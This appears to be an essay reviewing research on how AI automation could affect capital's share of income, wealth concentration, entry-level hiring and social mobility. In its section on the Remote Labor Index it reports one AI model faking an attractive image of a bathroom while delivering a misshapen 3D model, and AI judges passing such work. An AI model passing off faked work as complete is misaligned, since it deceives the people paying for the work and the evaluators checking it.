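
Y = [aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ]^(1/r),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight given to capital. The number r (which here has nothing to do with a rate of return) sets the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). If s is 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads businesses to use 2 per cent more capital per worker. When r is 0 the equation turns into Y = KᵃL¹⁻ᵃ, and s is 1.

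If businesses pay for capital and labour according to what the last unit of each adds to output, the capital share is

aKʳ / [aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ].

If a is 0.3 and the economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour, output is 1 and owners receive 30 per cent of it. Suppose capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. With s = 0.5, r is −1, so the capital share falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.7), or about 4 per cent. The table gives the results for three elasticities.

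| Elasticity | Output (from 1) | Capital share (from 30%) | Wage (from 0.70) | Return on a unit of capital (from 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 4% | 1.31 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 30% | 1.40 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 58% | 1.15 | 0.156 |

If capital grows tenfold and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, the owners of capital receive less than a fifth of their old income. If the elasticity is 2, their income grows more than fivefold. At that higher elasticity, a hundredfold increase in capital would raise their share of total income to 81 per cent, and a thousandfold increase would raise it to 93 per cent.

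Wages rise in all three cases. Even with an elasticity of 2, a worker earns 65 per cent more than before. Her children could be much better off than she was, so absolute mobility would continue, but they would have less and less chance of catching up with the children of owners.

### How the gaps would compound

The capital share affects the gap between families only because some own far more capital than others. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If nearly all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, incomes would be as unequal as wealth.

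Rich and poor Americans own different things. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes. Ordinary houses don't help build robots, so company shares would gain much more from automation. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, and the bottom half own 1 per cent. The Gini coefficient for shares is probably well over 0.9. As an illustration, Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95 for incomes after full automation. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

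Inequality would settle at that level if everyone then had the same saving rate, returns, taxes and luck, but small differences in saving or returns would make it grow. If two fortunes start equal and grow at 5 and 4 per cent a year, the first will be 2.6 times as large as the second after a century and nearly 18 times as large after three. Faster growth would speed this up. If both rates were ten times as high, at 50 and 40 per cent, the first fortune would be about 990 times as large after one century.

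The rich have tended to save more than the poor, though economists don't agree on why. They can also earn more on what they save. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. AI could make good investment advice cheap, but many of the fastest-growing companies are private, so only their founders, early employees and large investors can own a stake. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

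Trammell and Patel link that rise to the growing importance of technology whose value outsiders find hard to judge. They expect the rise to continue, partly because companies go public to reach more savers, and would gain little by doing so if a few people held nearly all the savings. AI might also counter the rise by helping small investors pool their money or assess companies with hard-to-judge technology. Trammell and Patel leave the net effect open, but doubt that the poor will ever earn higher returns than the rich.

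New companies have so far slowed the concentration of wealth from one generation to the next, because founders keep part of the biggest new fortunes. In Trammell and Patel's model, as in Rudolf's account, investors eventually stop needing founders, which removes one of the main forces that change which families are richest.

The other such force is heirs who waste their inheritance. Without wages, a family that spent its capital would have no way to rebuild it, so parents would have a strong reason to lock it into trusts that their descendants could not empty. Charitable foundations might grow too. American law requires most of them to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would barely slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

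Attitudes to risk would also affect who ended up richest. Suppose an investment is equally likely to lose the whole stake or to pay back three times as much, and people can make it once a year. A person who always stakes everything has the highest expected wealth but is almost certain to lose it all within a few years. One who stakes half her wealth will double it in good years and halve it in bad ones, so it typically doesn't grow. Staking a quarter makes wealth grow by about 6 per cent a year if good and bad years are equally common. This stake maximises long-run growth, and investors call the general formula for finding it the Kelly rule. If everyone had the same opportunities and saved at the same rate, nearly all wealth would eventually belong to people who invested roughly this way.

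Families could still move up or down the wealth ranking through thrift or luck, but only if they had something to invest, which a family with no capital and no wages would not. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a share of wealth in the distant future to start accumulating early and take unusually large risks, and they warn that most who try this will go bust.

### Why poor countries might stop catching up

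Over the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers and little equipment, so importing machines and methods made those workers much more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, investors would gain nothing by building factories where workers were plentiful. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person it began with. A country with a twentieth as much capital per person as the United States would have about a twentieth of its income per person, however quickly both grew.

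Natural resources would help only a few countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income. Even if the poorest countries owned all of them, their share of world income would be about 5 per cent, and foreigners already own much of the resources in those countries, including about half of South Africa's. Leigh warned that India and the Philippines could lose particular export industries, whereas Trammell and Patel describe cheap labour no longer being an advantage in any industry.

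### Does the capital share have to reach 100 per cent?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income, but points out that this share could rise from 30 to 70 or 80 per cent and stop there. As long as labour has some economic value, the share can approach 100 per cent only if capital grows without end, and owners will keep adding machines only while the next one earns enough to be worth buying.

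In the worked example with an elasticity of 2, the return on one more unit of capital is

0.09 + 0.21/√K.

Suppose the return on an extra machine starts at 30 per cent, falls to 15.6 per cent after capital has grown tenfold, and never goes below 9 per cent. Suppose also that owners need a return of 8 per cent, with 3 per cent to compensate them for waiting to spend their money and 5 per cent to replace machines that wear out. Another machine is then always worth buying, so capital grows without end and labour's share of income shrinks towards nothing.

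AI hardware also loses value when something better comes out. Albrecht thinks advanced chips might plausibly lose 30 per cent of their value a year to wear and obsolescence together, so their owner would need a return of 33 per cent. If obsolescence raised the required return in the example from 8 to 24 per cent, accumulation would stop once capital had nearly doubled, and the capital share would settle at 37.5 per cent. The rapid progress that lets AI replace workers would thus discourage people from buying so much of it.

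The 9 per cent floor depends on the units chosen, because the example begins with capital worth one year's output. If capital were worth three years' output, every return would be a third as high and the floor would be 3 per cent. Owners who needed 8 per cent would then stop at the same 37.5 per cent share. An advance that tripled what the same machines and workers could produce would bring the floor back to 9 per cent. The example therefore shows that the outcome depends on how the floor compares with the return owners need, but it doesn't predict either rate.

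Obsolescence may limit accumulation less than it seems to, because chips go out of date when newer ones do the same work for less. In the example, obsolescence accounts for 16 of the 24 percentage points. If this reflects a 16 per cent yearly fall in the price of machines, an owner loses that much on each machine she has, but her next one costs 16 per cent less. The yearly cost of using one unit of capital would start at 0.24 and fall to about 0.084 after six years. Since a unit always earns at least 0.09, accumulation would then start again and not stop. Albrecht also suggests that machines might run short of something like land or energy. That would be a more lasting limit, though it might not help workers.

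### A race between automation and investment

The production function above treats all labour as alike. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) instead breaks work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and ranks them by how much computing a machine would need to do them. As technology improves, machines can do tasks that need more computing. Production requires all the tasks, and doing more of one makes up only poorly for doing less of another.

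As long as there is enough capital, machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest, where workers are scarce and well paid. If automation outpaces investment, there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do. Some workers then have to do those tasks too, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

Wages can fall well before machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 61 per cent of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, which gives a wage of 1.40 in their equations. If capital stays fixed, the wage falls to 1.17 when 70 per cent of tasks are automated and to 0.50 at just over 82 per cent, while output rises by about 31 per cent from its starting level. If capital had doubled by then, the wage would have been about 1.44, slightly higher than at the start. In this model, investment in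 machines protects workers' pay until machines can do every task.

They simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise nearly in step with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
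| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long series of harder ones | Collapse, then start growing again after about year 9 |

In the baseline scenario, the economy grows by 18 per cent a year after full automation, while wages stay flat. Wages stay above zero because a person can still earn as much as a machine by doing the same work, but labour's share of income becomes negligible.

If some tasks always remain beyond machines, the effect on wages depends on how fast automation proceeds. With the settings in Korinek and Suh's model, wages keep rising in the long run if machines take over less than about 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and they rise fastest at about 9 per cent. At a steady pace above the 18 per cent threshold, wages collapse even though automation is never complete.

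The fourth scenario could permanently damage mobility, even though it looks reassuring over several decades. A family that sold its shares in year three to pay the rent would own nothing when wages recovered, while families that could afford to keep theirs would have earned very high returns for years. If full automation came later, the first family would enter it without capital.

A shortage of natural resources would make workers worse off. Korinek and Suh modify their business-as-usual scenario by adding a fixed supply of minerals, whose owners receive 10 per cent of income. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and after 25 they have fallen to what a machine earns its owner, because the shortage holds back investment while automation continues. The limit that Albrecht mentions could therefore keep machine owners from receiving everything and still leave workers with very little.

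In one variation of the model, workers differ in how easily machines can replace them, and a shrinking group of superstars earns ever higher wages while most people's labour loses its value. In another, automating research could raise both wages and the return on capital, because people and machines would both become more productive. Korinek and Suh also find that chips may earn exceptional returns until investors have built enough of them. A family that owned compute early could therefore get a head start, but not a permanently higher return.

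### Would the owners be people?

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, calling it "basic math", but he doesn't think the assumptions are plausible. They require property rights to hold, which Kulveit also questioned. They also require people to remain the main owners of capital and to keep making sensible decisions about it when machines think far better than they do.

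Mowshowitz finds it funny that Trammell and Patel consider charitable trusts as a growing class of owner but not AI systems. In their model, wealth goes to whoever saves most and invests best. An AI system with its own property would have no family to support and no desire for luxuries, so it could reinvest nearly everything. If such systems began with 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 50 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 40 per cent, they would own about 91 per cent after a century. A law against AI systems owning property might prevent this, but Mowshowitz thinks it would also make it very difficult for them to do business.

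He is less worried than Patel about wealth gaps between people. If he and his family had a thousand times as much as they do now and never aged, he would be happy for someone else to own a galaxy. But he takes seriously the danger that the rich will turn their wealth into power.

Mowshowitz also objects to Albrecht's method because he sees no point in asking how easily capital can replace labour in a world where it already has. The objection is fair for that world, but Albrecht is mostly concerned with the decades before it, when people would still do part of the work. Korinek and Suh's simulations show how differently wages could behave in that period. Albrecht also disagrees with Trammell and Patel about whether taxing capital would help workers during those decades.

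### How far machines have replaced workers so far

The evidence is fairly clear that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has been below 1 in the past. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their average was 0.9, but researchers are more likely to publish large, statistically significant estimates than small or uncertain ones. Correcting for this reduced the average to 0.5. When Gechert and colleagues also gave more weight to the methods they consider best, it fell to 0.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that reaches no higher than 0.6. In the worked example, with an elasticity of 0.3, a tenfold rise in capital would cut the capital share from 30 to about 0.2 per cent.

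These estimates support Trammell and Patel over Piketty, but they provide little evidence about labour-replacing AI. They come from an economy in which nearly every machine needed an operator, and the elasticity could change once machines can run without one.

Tests of whether AI can do paid work are more informative about the present. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as redesigning a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects worth $144,000, an average of $600 each. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

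In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5 per cent, or 6 of the 240 projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3 per cent in November, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent.

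Better models account for only part of the early improvement. For the July results, the testers also gave the agents better software, up to 24 hours for each project and a second AI to criticise their drafts. But an employer could do the same, and the spending limit for Fable 5 was $150 a project, a quarter of the average price of the human work.

In July, people still had to check the results. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human judges on older models, but it passed 17.9 per cent of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people accepted only 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and the 3D model it delivered was a misshapen block. Anyone who opened the file in the right program could see this, but AI judges weren't yet good at using such programs. As long as that is true, more AI output creates more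 work for people who can check it. Complementary tasks keep wages up in the same way in Korinek and Suh's model.

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models scored 65 per cent on average against the standards Epoch uses for human work. An employer would still have to find and fix what was missing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two strongest available, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee.

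Wages in Korinek and Suh's model could not withstand the pace of change on the Remote Labor Index if the whole economy sustained it. The share of projects that the best agent could not complete to a professional standard fell from 97.5 to 58.7 per cent in about 13 months. That is a drop of 40 per cent, compared with the model's threshold of about 18 per cent a year. But the index covers only remote computer work, so it leaves out nurses and plumbers. Employers also take time to adopt AI, and the remaining projects may be harder.

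Economists could not tell a temporary bout of automation from the start of full automation by falling wages alone, because in both cases wages would fall at first and returns on capital would be high. As investment caught up after a temporary bout, labour would become scarce again, wages would recover and the return on machines would fall. If machines had replaced labour, owners could keep building them for decades without wages recovering or returns falling.

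## Are the routes upward narrowing?

Most people who rise today do so by getting a job, learning on it and moving to a better one. AI could widen or narrow that route long before machines can do all paid work. So far, studies of how AI affects beginners' work and studies of how many beginners employers hire point in opposite directions.

### Beginners gain most from AI's help

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The assistant was trained on millions of past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, and suggested what to ask customers and how to explain the answer. Agents using it solved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents solved 30 to 34 per cent more, while the most experienced gained little. Agents with two months'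 experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant, as Leigh recounts.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, list similar results from other office work. In an experiment with 758 consultants, AI improved the weaker performers' work by about 43 per cent and the better half's by 17 per cent. In three trials with 4,867 software developers, an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26 per cent, and less experienced developers gained more.

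Everyone in those studies already had the job, so their employers had chosen them for broadly similar skills. Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI also narrows the gap between people with very different schooling. They recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished high school and completed less than half of a further qualification, while the others had completed more than half of one. Each participant had to answer an email from an imaginary boss, using several sources of information to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

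Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.83 in the more educated group, so the gap shrank to 0.14, about a quarter of its original size. In the chat logs, the more educated participants wrote more detailed requests and organised their work with the assistant better, which helps explain why some of the gap remained.

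Part of the gap returned when the researchers took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the root of the problem and recall some details. Among people who had used AI, the less educated scored 0.20 standard deviations below the more educated. They still scored 0.17 standard deviations above less educated people who had never had the assistant, so they had learned something from the task. The people who did best after losing the assistant had relied on it heavily and worked hard themselves.

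AI doesn't always favour beginners. One study of more than 160,000 software developers found productivity gains mainly among the experienced, and stronger debaters gained more in a university debating competition. The Argentine experiment also lasted only about 20 minutes, and its participants were working for a gift card. Employers who reject all applicants without degrees won't find out how well those applicants work with AI.

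### Young Americans are getting fewer first jobs

Employers in the United States seem to be hiring fewer beginners in the occupations where AI is most useful, even if AI makes beginners more productive. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and divided the ranking into fifths.

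Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore had 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had matched the others' growth (89 rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

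Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, so there is no sign of mass unemployment. Employers mostly hired fewer young people and kept the ones they had. The declines came in occupations where people tend to use AI to do a task for them. In occupations where they use it more to support their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge people can write down, which is most of what a new graduate has, and worse at what people learn through practice.

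Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP payroll data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) traces that discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. Leigh cites research that attributes the gap to working from home, which makes new employees harder to train and supervise. But the gap remains when the payroll researchers account for remote work or exclude technology companies, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

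Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms as well as occupations. They used online résumés from about 65 million people at more than 280,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 3.7 per cent of firms had done so by March 2025, but these were large firms with about 16 per cent of the jobs. Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell by about 9 per cent at adopters, relative to other firms, within six quarters. Senior employment at adopters continued to grow as before.

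If the adopters also employed 16 per cent of juniors and other firms hired as usual, a 9 per cent fall would remove about 1.4 per cent of all junior jobs in the data. The effect on the whole market is small, though it could grow as more firms adopt AI.

The fall began within months of ChatGPT's release, when AI could do far less than it can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon. They point out that junior hiring could recover if those firms expected too much of AI. The payroll data showed no recovery as of June 2026, when the gap was still growing.

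The broadest estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and the group RAISE US. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. The country has about 31.9 million such jobs, and the trend from 2005 to 2019 would have led to about 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off", because employers never hired them.

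The 1.5 million figure is the gap from a trend line, not a count of jobs lost to AI. The researchers say that the end of the pandemic hiring boom and higher borrowing costs may have contributed. Their figures for job advertisements are more closely tied to AI and show a smaller decline. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average. In the economy as a whole, it hardly changed.

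Graduates in computer science and related subjects have fared much worse than these averages. Their job market is now about as tough as in a major recession, according to data that Palmer (2026) describes in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*.

### Weaker signs in Denmark and Australia

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check whether the employers using AI were the ones hiring fewer young people, which the payroll researchers could not. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of earnings, hours and employment up to December 2024.

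Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that didn't, even when the employer also paid for special chatbots and training. Workers who used chatbots earned no more and worked no fewer hours than similar workers who didn't, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent.

This counts against the idea that employers give their staff chatbots, find they need fewer juniors and stop hiring them, but AI could still affect hiring in other ways. An employer might freeze junior hiring because it expects AI to improve, whether or not its staff use chatbots today. The American firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study went beyond encouraging chatbot use by recruiting specialists to build AI into the business. The Danish records also end 18 months before the American payroll data,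 and AI agents became much more capable in that time.

There is also some evidence for the optimists from Denmark. Chatbot users were more likely than similar non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT came out, most often moving into IT support or office work, where employers don't require formal credentials. Those who changed occupation tended to move into better-paid work, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. Autor hopes AI will give people access to expertise they could never afford, which would lead to moves like these. But ambitious people may be more eager both to try chatbots and to change jobs. There were also too few of these moves to raise chatbot users' average earnings.

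Australian government economists compared 355 occupations for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), using data up to February 2026. They found no evidence of large-scale job losses from AI, and the job market for young workers and graduates was "not showing broad deterioration", according to Information Age's *AI not causing mass layoffs in Australia says govt*. But earlier government research found that some employers were hiring fewer entry-level workers. Employment has also grown more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, according to The Daily Aus' *Women, uni grads' jobs at highest risk of AI automation*.

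The fall in early-career jobs in occupations exposed to AI is better established than its cause. The American company data make AI a plausible part of the explanation, but the Danish data suggest that it was not the main part before 2025.

### How beginners can catch up and still find fewer jobs

The studies of novices and the studies of hiring can both be right. Suppose a company's customers bring it 1,200 problems an hour. It employs 300 novices, who each solve 2 an hour, and 200 veterans, who each solve 3. AI then raises a novice's output by 30 per cent, to 2.6, and leaves a veteran's unchanged. A novice's output therefore rises from two-thirds of a veteran's to 87 per cent. The table shows how many people the company needs in this and other cases.

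| Case | Novices | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 300 | 200 |
| Novices work 30% faster | 231 | 200 |
| Novices work 30% faster, and AI solves 200 problems an hour by itself | 154 | 200 |
| Novices work 30% faster, and customers bring 15% more problems | 300 | 200 |
| Novices work 30% faster and replace some veterans | 300 | 140 |

If the amount of work stays the same and the company keeps its veterans, the improvement that helps novices catch up also eliminates 69 of their jobs. If AI also handles the easiest problems on its own, nearly half the novices' jobs disappear. Novices keep all their jobs if faster service attracts 15 per cent more work, or if the company lets them do work that veterans used to do.

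Hosseini and Lichtinger modelled these forces formally and tested them by having a language model list the tasks in a sample of job advertisements. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became rarer in adopters' advertisements for juniors. They found little sign that juniors were taking over senior work instead.

Replacing veterans with novices would have mixed effects on mobility anyway. In the last row of the table, there are as many first jobs as before but 60 fewer better jobs to move up to. Experienced workers are paid well partly because beginners can't do the job as well. If AI lets beginners match them within weeks, the pay gap between junior and senior staff may narrow because seniors earn less.

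A company that hires fewer beginners will have fewer experienced workers later. When they become scarce and expensive, it may start training beginners again. But a trained employee can leave for a rival, so each company has a reason to let others do the training.

AI could also change what people learn in the entry-level jobs that remain. Heck suggested in testimony to a US Senate committee that this may matter more than the number of jobs. For instance, a bookkeeper whose software reconciles the accounts may never learn to spot fraud. The trials of AI in education suggest that a good AI assistant could teach her faster than a busy manager would, but an employer who wants the accounts done quickly may prefer an assistant that does them for her.

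### Whose children lose the first rung?

A shortage of first jobs reduces relative mobility only if it hurts people from poorer families more than others. Payroll records and résumés don't contain parents' incomes, so the American hiring studies can't directly show whether it does.

Poorer families might not lose the most. Jobs in programming or finance go mainly to graduates, who come disproportionately from well-off families. If these jobs became scarce, well-off families could lose part of their advantage, and relative mobility might even rise for a time. But a parent who knows the manager becomes more useful when a hundred people apply for each opening, and wealthy parents can also support a child through a year of unpaid internships.

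Hosseini and Lichtinger found that among juniors at firms that adopted AI, employment fell most, in relative terms, for graduates of mid-ranked universities, and less for graduates of the most and least prestigious ones. This pattern doesn't fit a simple account in which AIeither spares the elite or levels everyone. A degree from an ordinary university has been a common way for children of modest means to enter a profession, so larger losses among these graduates may narrow a route upward. The losses can also last, because early earnings strongly influence lifetime earnings.

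To move from low-paid work to something better, people without degrees rely heavily on what Heck calls gateway jobs, such as secretarial, bookkeeping and customer-service jobs. These consist largely of standardised tasks, such as entering data and answering common questions. Half of the ten largest occupations with high exposure to AI are gateway jobs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects falling demand for all five over the next decade.

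According to EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026), the consultancy McKinsey projects that by 2035 automation could reduce the need for labour in 41 per cent of the exposed hours that Latino Americans work and 40 per cent of those that Black Americans work, compared with 37 per cent for White Americans and 36 per cent for Asian Americans. In the remaining exposed hours, it expects technology to support workers or free them for other tasks. These projections depend on McKinsey's own judgement of what companies will automate, a subject on which it sells advice.

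A difference of at most five percentage points is small for a ten-year forecast, but the racial imbalance is much larger in some occupations. McKinsey expects demand for postal mail sorters to fall by more than half, and Black workers hold 37 per cent of those jobs, about three times their share of the workforce. Latino workers make up 43 per cent of hand packers. Physical tasks take up 39 per cent of Latino workers' hours and 35 per cent of Black workers', compared with 26 per cent of White workers'. The effect on Black and Latino workers therefore depends heavily on how quickly robots become cheap, which is harder to predict than the spread of software.

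McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) expects the economy to create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. It estimates that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation. More than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of the wage scale, while about 60 per cent of the growth is in the higher-paid two-fifths.

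If people in declining jobs could move into the growing ones, upward mobility would increase greatly. But only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and about 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. An AI assistant might help a warehouse packer learn what a nurse needs to know, but she would still need the licence, and the time and money to earn it. Cruces and colleagues found that AI can make up for much of a missing education within a task, but it can't satisfy a rule that the worker must have a diploma. Licensing boards and employers would have to accept other proof of ability before these people could benefit fully.

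McKinsey projects that low-paid workers will lose most, whereas the hiring studies find that the losses fall on young people in office jobs. The hiring studies measure what has happened since chatbots appeared, while McKinsey includes other kinds of automation and looks as far ahead as 2035. Young office workers could therefore lose ground now and low-paid workers later.

### Who can use the best AI?

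To compete using AI, people also need access to good models. The argument from ownership implies that a few companies could price others out of the strongest models or keep those models for themselves. How much that would matter depends on how concentrated the industry is and how far the best models are ahead of those anyone can use.

The number of chatbots on sale is a poor measure of how concentrated the AI industry is. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that models from different companies may rely on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon combine cloud computing with AI models and popular software, while NVIDIA holds a strategic position in advanced chips. A company that owns several of these businesses can spend its profits on more computing power, which leads to better models and more customers.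 It can also reserve scarce chips and electricity years ahead. A newcomer may have to rent computing power from its competitors.

Customers also become harder to win back, because a business that has adapted its data, security and staff training to one provider will find it expensive to leave. University researchers can study small models, but often lack the computing power to test what companies claim about the largest ones. Some accept free cloud credits, which may steer them towards subjects that suit the provider.

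Marciniak's cases and mechanisms explain how concentration could last, but they don't show that ordinary users are falling behind. Two or three companies could own nearly all the compute and still sell good AI cheaply to everyone if they competed hard.

The best AI can become more expensive even as any given ability becomes cheaper, so falling prices don't settle the question either. Suppose the price of AI output halves in a year, but the new best agents use four times as much output per task as the old ones. Work at last year's best standard would then cost half as much, while work at the new best standard would cost twice what the best used to cost. Sharp and colleagues point out that complex tasks use more computing and that companies charge more for more capable models. They expect broad access to basic agents but continuing inequality in the most valuable uses.

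Results on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, show why people may disagree about whether the gap is growing. Between July and November 2026, the lead of Anthropic's best model over a leading OpenAI model grew from 9.5 percentage points to about 20, but the ratio of their scores fell from 2.5 to about 2. OpenAI's November model also scored higher than Anthropic's July model, so Anthropic was at most about four months ahead on this test. These are all commercial models from leading companies, so the comparison doesn't show how far behind someone using a free or open-weight model would be.

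People who rely on free AI models can face a growing disadvantage even if those models stay a constant number of months behind the best. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish keeps doubling every seven months, a free model that stayed seven months behind would manage tasks half as long as the best model could. The gap would grow from 4 hours to 40 as the best model went from 8-hour tasks to 80-hour tasks.

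Such a gap matters little to someone who wants help understanding a tenancy agreement, because a good enough model will do, but it matters more when people compete for limited places. Sharp and colleagues suggest that parents could use agents to manage their children's educational opportunities and professional contacts. A school with 50 places will still admit 50 children when every application gets better, so poorer children could have more help than any earlier generation without being more likely to get in.

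In other situations AI would help poorer people most. AI agents could find the benefits people are entitled to and fill in the forms, a burden that falls mainly on those with low incomes. ChatGPT has also spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries, which suggests basic access is less of an obstacle than it was for earlier, more technical tools.

Giving everyone the same AI could widen the gaps between them. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. On average it had no significant effect on revenues and profits, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well did better with it, and those who had been doing badly did worse. Unlike a support agent, who receives suggestions for the problem in front of her, an entrepreneur must decide which problems to raise and which advice to ignore. That may favour those who already have good judgement.

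Ordinary AI is becoming widely available, while the leading companies keep an advantage in demanding work. The evidence doesn't show that the gap between the best AI and what most people can use is growing.

### Earlier signs of falling mobility

All of this evidence is indirect, because it will be decades before anyone can observe AI's effect on mobility between generations. Income starts to be a fair guide to a person's career in their mid-thirties. Someone who is 22 in 2026 will reach that age around 2040, and a child born in 2026 will reach it around 2061. By then it may be too late to reverse a decline, so earlier signs are worth tracking.

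First jobs respond the most quickly to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks young workers' employment by their exposure to AI, and the researchers plan to update its main results every month. It would be more useful here if it also grouped young workers by their parents' income. Countries such as Denmark, whose official registers can link workers to their parents, could do this now. Relative mobility would probably fall if only children from poorer families lost entry-level jobs, but it need not fall if children from rich and poor families lost them at the same rate.

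Researchers could then follow people who do get a first job and count how many have moved to a much better one five years later. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a very small rise in promotions of juniors at firms that adopted AI. If promotions kept rising while hiring fell, fewer people would get a first job, but those who did would advance faster.

If the optimists are right that AI lets anyone start a business, a growing share of successful founders should come from families without money or connections. To test this, researchers would have to count only companies that survive and earn their owners a living, since AI makes it easy to launch thousands that never find a customer. They would also need to find out who funded those companies. If Rudolf is right that investors will eventually do without founders, outsiders should find it harder to raise money even as the cost of starting a company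 falls.

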